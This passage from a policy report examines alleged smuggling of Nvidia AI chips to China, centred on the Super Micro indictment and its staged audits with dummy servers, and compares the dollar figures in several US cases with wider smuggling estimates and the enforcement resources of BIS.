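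Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in The Wire China that even if Nvidia checked its own customers perfectly, its chips could still be smuggled if a server maker did not check the next buyer. Nvidia told the same publication that it sells mainly to well-known partners, who work with it to ensure that sales follow the rules. This leaves much of the checking to companies like Lenovo, which also want to make the sale.

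The chipmaker can check further down the chain, however. In the Georgia case, the chips' manufacturer tried and failed to verify the Thai end user before the first order fell through, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Doing this for every order would delay honest buyers. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, favors asking sellers for more checks but thinks that eliminating smuggling would cost the government too much. A reasonable compromise would be to contact the end user whenever a new or long-inactive company places an order worth millions of dollars.

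### The Super Micro scheme

The accused in the Manhattan case include Liaw, a co-founder of the seller, Super Micro, and Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office. They allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors identify only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.

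Many of the servers went from US assembly plants to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but they do not give an overall total. The conspiracy began around October 2023, according to the indictment as reported in China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

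The timing of the $510 million may be related to a rule change. In January 2025 the US government announced a worldwide license requirement, later abandoned, that exporters expected to apply from May 13. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, Liaw texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" This message alone proves little, since a salesperson with an honest customer in Southeast Asia would also have hurried. The later exchanges are more damaging. In March 2025 the executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about orders. In August, when a broker sent a link to a Justice Department announcement of new chip-smuggling arrests, Liaw allegedly replied with a string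 of sobbing emojis and kept working with Chang and Sun.

### How the alleged scheme survived inspection

Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer worldwide in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue, Gerut reported. As its purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team held shipments and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang, a Super Micro employee, is also accused of helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for the servers.

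For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from within Super Micro. The next audit, in August 2025, was meant to be stricter. Prosecutors allege that Chang and Sun, the contractor, filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas of Super Micro servers because the real ones had already gone to China. Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. While the audit was supposedly under way, Super Micro's compliance employee was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun told Liaw that the audit had counted 2,107 units in three warehouses. According to the indictment, Liaw answered, "That's spectacular!", and placed new orders within days.

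Gerut refers to hundreds of dummies at the August audit, while the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants staged thousands. If the higher figure is correct, most of the 2,107 units were fake.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own officer to check that the servers were still with Company-1. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, attached them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies. Heat softens the glue, so a sticker can come off intact. An inspector can compare serial numbers with sales records, and a replica with a genuine number would pass that check. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and prosecutors published images from the footage. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered the officer's questions under the name "Michael"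 and claimed to work for Company-1's law firm.

Sun has since pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The messages and the August audit will be central at Liaw's trial, because the public allegations place Sun and a broker at the warehouse in December, but not Liaw.

### When the seller's own people are accused

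Super Micro says the three men acted against the company. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (Supermicro, 2026) describes the alleged conduct as a violation of the company's policies and compliance controls, and calls its compliance program "robust". Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later wrote that the company had been deceived. In August 2026 Super Micro announced that an investigation led by its board had found no evidence that current members of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, according to Gerut (2026). Because the finding is limited to current members, it does not cover Liaw, who had left the board in March.

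Super Micro had faced a smaller case of this kind before. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and paid about $455,000 in penalties to three government departments. It had set up an internal export control program before the government charged it. Neither Liaw nor the other two founders were charged in that case. Super Micro had therefore known for almost twenty years how a buyer in a permitted country could hide one in a prohibited country, though the old case is not evidence against anyone now.

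Super Micro's compliance team was already suspicious enough to hold shipments, so better background checks on customers, which might have stopped Hao Global, would have helped much less in this case. According to prosecutors, the company's controls failed because sales executives could get the holds removed and influence who carried out an audit. A company can reduce that risk by letting only the compliance department release held orders and having the board choose auditors who do not depend on the sales staff. Unannounced visits would also leave less time to bring in 100 workers and fill a warehouse with replicas.

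Auditors could also use tests that detect dummy servers. Software can read the serial numbers of Nvidia's data center GPUs, so an inspector can pick a few servers at random, have them switched on and compare the numbers with the sales records. Even without this test, the August count should have prompted questions about why Company-1 was keeping about 2,000 servers in warehouses while ordering more, when it supposedly had data centers for them. AI servers are expensive and lose value quickly, so a genuine customer would have wanted them running.

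## How much smuggling the cases reveal and how much they miss

The dollar figures in these cases are hard to compare. Some give the value of goods that allegedly reached China. Others count orders that failed, sales to a middleman, or money that buyers sent to the defendants.

### What each dollar figure measures

| Case | Figure | What it measures | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | Chips exported from 2022 to 2025 | Alleged; a guilty plea very probably belongs to this case |
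| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million | Money wired from China | Alleged |
| Houston | At least $160 million | Chips exported, plus chips the group tried to export | Admitted by Hsu |
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion | Servers sold to Company-1 in 2024 and 2025 | Alleged; Sun has pleaded guilty to conspiracy |
| Super Micro | At least $510 million | Servers sent on to China in a few weeks of 2025 | Alleged; part of the $2.5 billion |
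| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | Servers smuggled to China | Alleged |
| Georgia | About $170 million | One order that never went through | Alleged |

In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, published in late November, Dennis (2026) added up $510 million, $300 million, $160 million and $3.89 million and reported a total of roughly $974 million in diverted chips and servers. According to a note on Dennis's chart, the figures measure slightly different things. A day later, the total appeared in the headline of Faisal (2026), *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*.

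The total is unreliable because it overcounts one case and undercounts or omits others. The $160 million Houston figure includes chips that never left the United States. Hsu's plea agreement indicates that 1,776 GPUs reached China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. At Lenovo's prices, those GPUs were worth about $41 million, a quarter of the Houston figure. The Super Micro figure covers only a few weeks of a trade that allegedly lasted two years, and the total leaves out ALX.

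The Janford figure is a sum of bank transfers. The Justice Department also reports transfers in the Houston case, saying that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million from China. If Dennis had used that figure for Houston, the total would have been about $110 million lower.

### From dollars to chips

Based on the Houston orders, $23,000 is a fair estimate of the price of an H100 or H200 sold on a baseboard. Hsu's first order was 60 baseboards for $10.8 million, or $22,500 per GPU if each board held eight. The second was 2,400 GPUs for $55.6 million, or about $23,200 each.

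Whole servers cost more per GPU because they also contain processors, memory, storage, network cards and power supplies. In the Earthmade case, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per GPU with eight GPUs in each. The failed Georgia order had a similar price, averaging about $227,000 per server even though a fifth of the servers contained no controlled chip.

| Goods | Value | GPUs at $23,000 | GPUs at $35,000 |
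|---|---|---|---|
| ALX, one 2023 invoice | $28.4 million | 1,200 | 800 |
| Earthmade, all servers | $300 million | 13,000 | 8,600 |
| Super Micro, a few weeks of 2025 | $510 million | 22,200 | 14,600 |
| Super Micro, all sales to Company-1 | $2.5 billion | 108,700 | 71,400 |

The higher price suits the Earthmade and Super Micro cases better because both concern servers. Using it for those two cases and adding the 1,776 GPUs from Houston and Janford's 400 A100s gives a total of about 26,000 chips if only $510 million of the Super Micro servers reached China, and about 83,000 if all $2.5 billion did. The Super Micro indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that "most of the servers" were diverted. If that means at least half by value, the total is above 47,000.

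These counts assume that every server held eight controlled GPUs and that the ALX goods went to China. The counts would be lower if many of the Super Micro servers contained B200s, which cost more than H100s but also have more computing power. Epoch AI assumes that half the chips in the Super Micro case were B200s and estimates that the full $2.5 billion covered about 80,000 chips, with the computing power of 141,000 H100s.

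### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Its median estimate of their computing power is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 26,000 to 83,000 chips in the US cases would be 6% to 18% of the 466,000.

Epoch AI uses two methods to reach its estimate. On the export side, it lists allegations from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips. It discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess, which draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The estimate depends heavily on this rate. If 100,000 chips were detected, the total would be one million at a detection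 rate of 10%, but only 125,000 at 80%.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise and reporters can find them. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, but the assumed sales per dealer range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the export side.

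Super Micro's customer Company-1 and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that no US prosecution covers, account for almost 90% of the computing power on the list of allegations. If either allegation proves greatly exaggerated, the export-side estimate will fall sharply. But the list dates from April 2026 and leaves out Earthmade's alleged exports in 2023 and 2024, so a $300 million scheme could evidently stay out of public view for two years.

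The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found smuggling on a limited scale and warned that it might grow.

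The newer estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and reached a total equivalent to 452,000 H100s.

Trade statistics provide a separate check on the scale of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have a reason to hide the trade in Malaysia but little reason to hide it in China, so the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. Trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how countries record goods in transit, and some of these servers may have contained no AI chips. Still, the gap exceeds the total value of the goods in all the US cases.

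Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is roughly a third of its estimate of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger total, equal to 2.8 million H100s with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, partly because it includes foreign servers that Chinese users reach over the internet. Smuggled chips would make up about a quarter of that larger total. The US cases alone account for between 1% and 6%, depending mainly on how many of the Super Micro servers reached China.

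### Trade that the US cases leave out

A case reaches a US court only after someone notices the trade, and prosecutors usually need a defendant, a company or goods in the United States. A broker in Malaysia who buys servers locally and sells them to Shenzhen may never appear in a US case, although US export rules still apply to the chips. Even when prosecutors can bring a case, charges can take a long time. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment made the allegations public.

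Taiwan has prosecuted one group itself. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reported. The B300 is newer than any chip in the five main US cases. At eight GPUs per server, the 74 servers would have held 592 GPUs.

The Megaspeed inquiry concerns far larger quantities. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, for at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 in its own inspections, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. The roughly 50,000 missing GPUs may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not see. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, has studied the ownership of an unnamed $4.6 billion chip importer under US scrutiny.

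Megaspeed's history gives reason for suspicion. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singapore company became its owner and three weeks after Washington barred unlicensed chip sales to firms headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* It later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. If Megaspeed was run from China, those sales could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

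Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the House in a written statement on December 1, 2026, that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026). Two days later he told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof of diversion but was still investigating. He said Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and seemed unwilling to let Nvidia check every box (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia then stopped selling to the company. Huang is not a disinterested witness, because he has acknowledged a relationship with a Megaspeed executive that Nvidia's board did not know about. The Justice Department is also investigating.

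Huang was clearer about smuggling in general. He told the committee's chairman that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. A year earlier, Nvidia had called reports of such schemes "far-fetched", Gizmodo noted. Huang said the smuggling happened several sales down the chain from Nvidia, but he did not tell the senators how many chips had been diverted.

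Some Chinese access to Nvidia chips is lawful and does not belong in a smuggling total. CBS News found in November 2026 that Chinese-owned US companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some had leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The export rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, though sending the chips on to China without a license would still be a crime. One Chinese-owned firm in the United States, Aivres, is an affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur and was a main supplier to Megaspeed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

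Chinese companies could also generally rent computing power legally on servers abroad. The rule of November 16, 2026, restricts such rentals when they involve large quantities of chips that the companies are not allowed to buy, which may increase demand for smuggled chips.

### What buyers in China can do with the chips

Nvidia refuses to support smuggled chips and argues that data centers are too complex to be worth building with them. This argument is stronger for a huge training cluster than for smaller ones, because a server with eight GPUs works as a unit and a buyer can keep spares. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay for hardware they could not use.

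Lennart Heim, the independent analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like the Houston one could not supply the clusters of 100,000 to a million GPUs that frontier AI development requires. This is also true of the US cases together, since even 83,000 chips, spread over several schemes and an unknown number of buyers, are too few for the smallest such cluster. Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled computing power is comparable to what the US developer xAI had at the end of 2025. But developers train large models on chips linked by fast networks, so the total is a poor guide to what any one Chinese company could train. In early 2026 an anonymous Trump administration official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. If so, at least one leading developer had obtained enough of them to train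 a model.

Heim thinks smaller quantities could still go to research institutions or military users, who often run simulations on modest clusters. Nicholas Ganjei, the chief federal prosecutor in Houston, called the chips "integral to modern military applications". Nvidia replies that China has plenty of domestic chips for its armed forces, and points to military guidelines and tenders that favor Chinese products such as Huawei's. Some units may still want Nvidia's chips despite that preference. But the announcements of the Houston and Super Micro cases identify no military customer, so they establish only a risk of military use.

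### Punishment for exporting a chip since cleared for sale

The Justice Department announced the Houston case on the same day that President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China, and many of the Houston chips were H200s. Tom's Hardware pointed out that some of the Super Micro servers might now qualify for a license too. It can seem unfair to imprison someone for exporting a product the government has since decided to let China buy.

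The rules in force at the time of the export apply. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of meat dealers under a wartime price regulation that the government had revoked before the indictment. The argument for applying the old rule is stronger here, because the H200 still needs a license and the defendants had none.

A licensing officer can ask who the customer is, refuse a military laboratory and attach conditions to a sale, while a smuggler sells to whoever pays. After smuggled chips have passed through three or four companies under false names, nobody in Washington knows who has them, so smuggling can still do harm even when sales to approved customers are legal. The policy change does weaken the claim that every H200 in China is a serious danger. Defense lawyers can reasonably raise that at sentencing, but it doesn't help defendants who exported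 B200s.

### Deterrence and the resources of BIS

The profits are large. At the resale prices Epoch AI reports, the 480 GPUs in Hsu's first order would have sold for $5 million to $11 million more than Lenovo charged, before shipping and bribes or fees to intermediaries. In the Georgia case, Kelly drafted a message promising partners "millions of dollars in profits per order", according to the Justice Department. The one known prison sentence that very probably comes from these cases is a year and a day.

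There is little sign so far that the prosecutions have deterred experienced smugglers. Liaw allegedly kept working with Chang and Sun after reading about arrests in August 2025, and Sun was switching labels on dummy servers that December, a month after the Tampa arrests. But they were already deeply involved, and the prosecutions may have deterred newcomers, who would not appear in court records. Epoch AI's estimates cannot show whether the prosecutions reduced smuggling, because they end in 2025, only months after the first charges, and the increase Epoch finds from 2024 to 2025 partly reflects tighter rules on legal sales.

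Civil penalties make enforcement against chip smugglers look stronger than it is. In May 2026 Fortune reported that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in 12 months. Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of that, for shipping chip-making equipment to China, and Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay $95 million over chip design technology. Prison terms and seizures matter more than fines against a shell company like Hao Global, which lacks the assets and reputation that these larger companies have to protect.

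Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2024 to administer and enforce all US export controls. That is less than 40% of the value of the servers that allegedly reached China in those few weeks of 2025. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, described "chronic underresourcing" at the bureau, CyberScoop reported. Staff have been leaving steadily since early 2025, and the administration forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technological progress, according to The Wire China.

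Paying informants would be a cheap way to find more schemes. In the Houston case, agents found the chips through a tip about the New Jersey warehouse from someone who had no prospect of a reward. Erich Grunewald of IAPS supports a bill in Congress that would encourage such tips, and he wants informants to be eligible for a share of the penalty. A warehouse worker or junior employee could then earn more by reporting a scheme than by helping with it.
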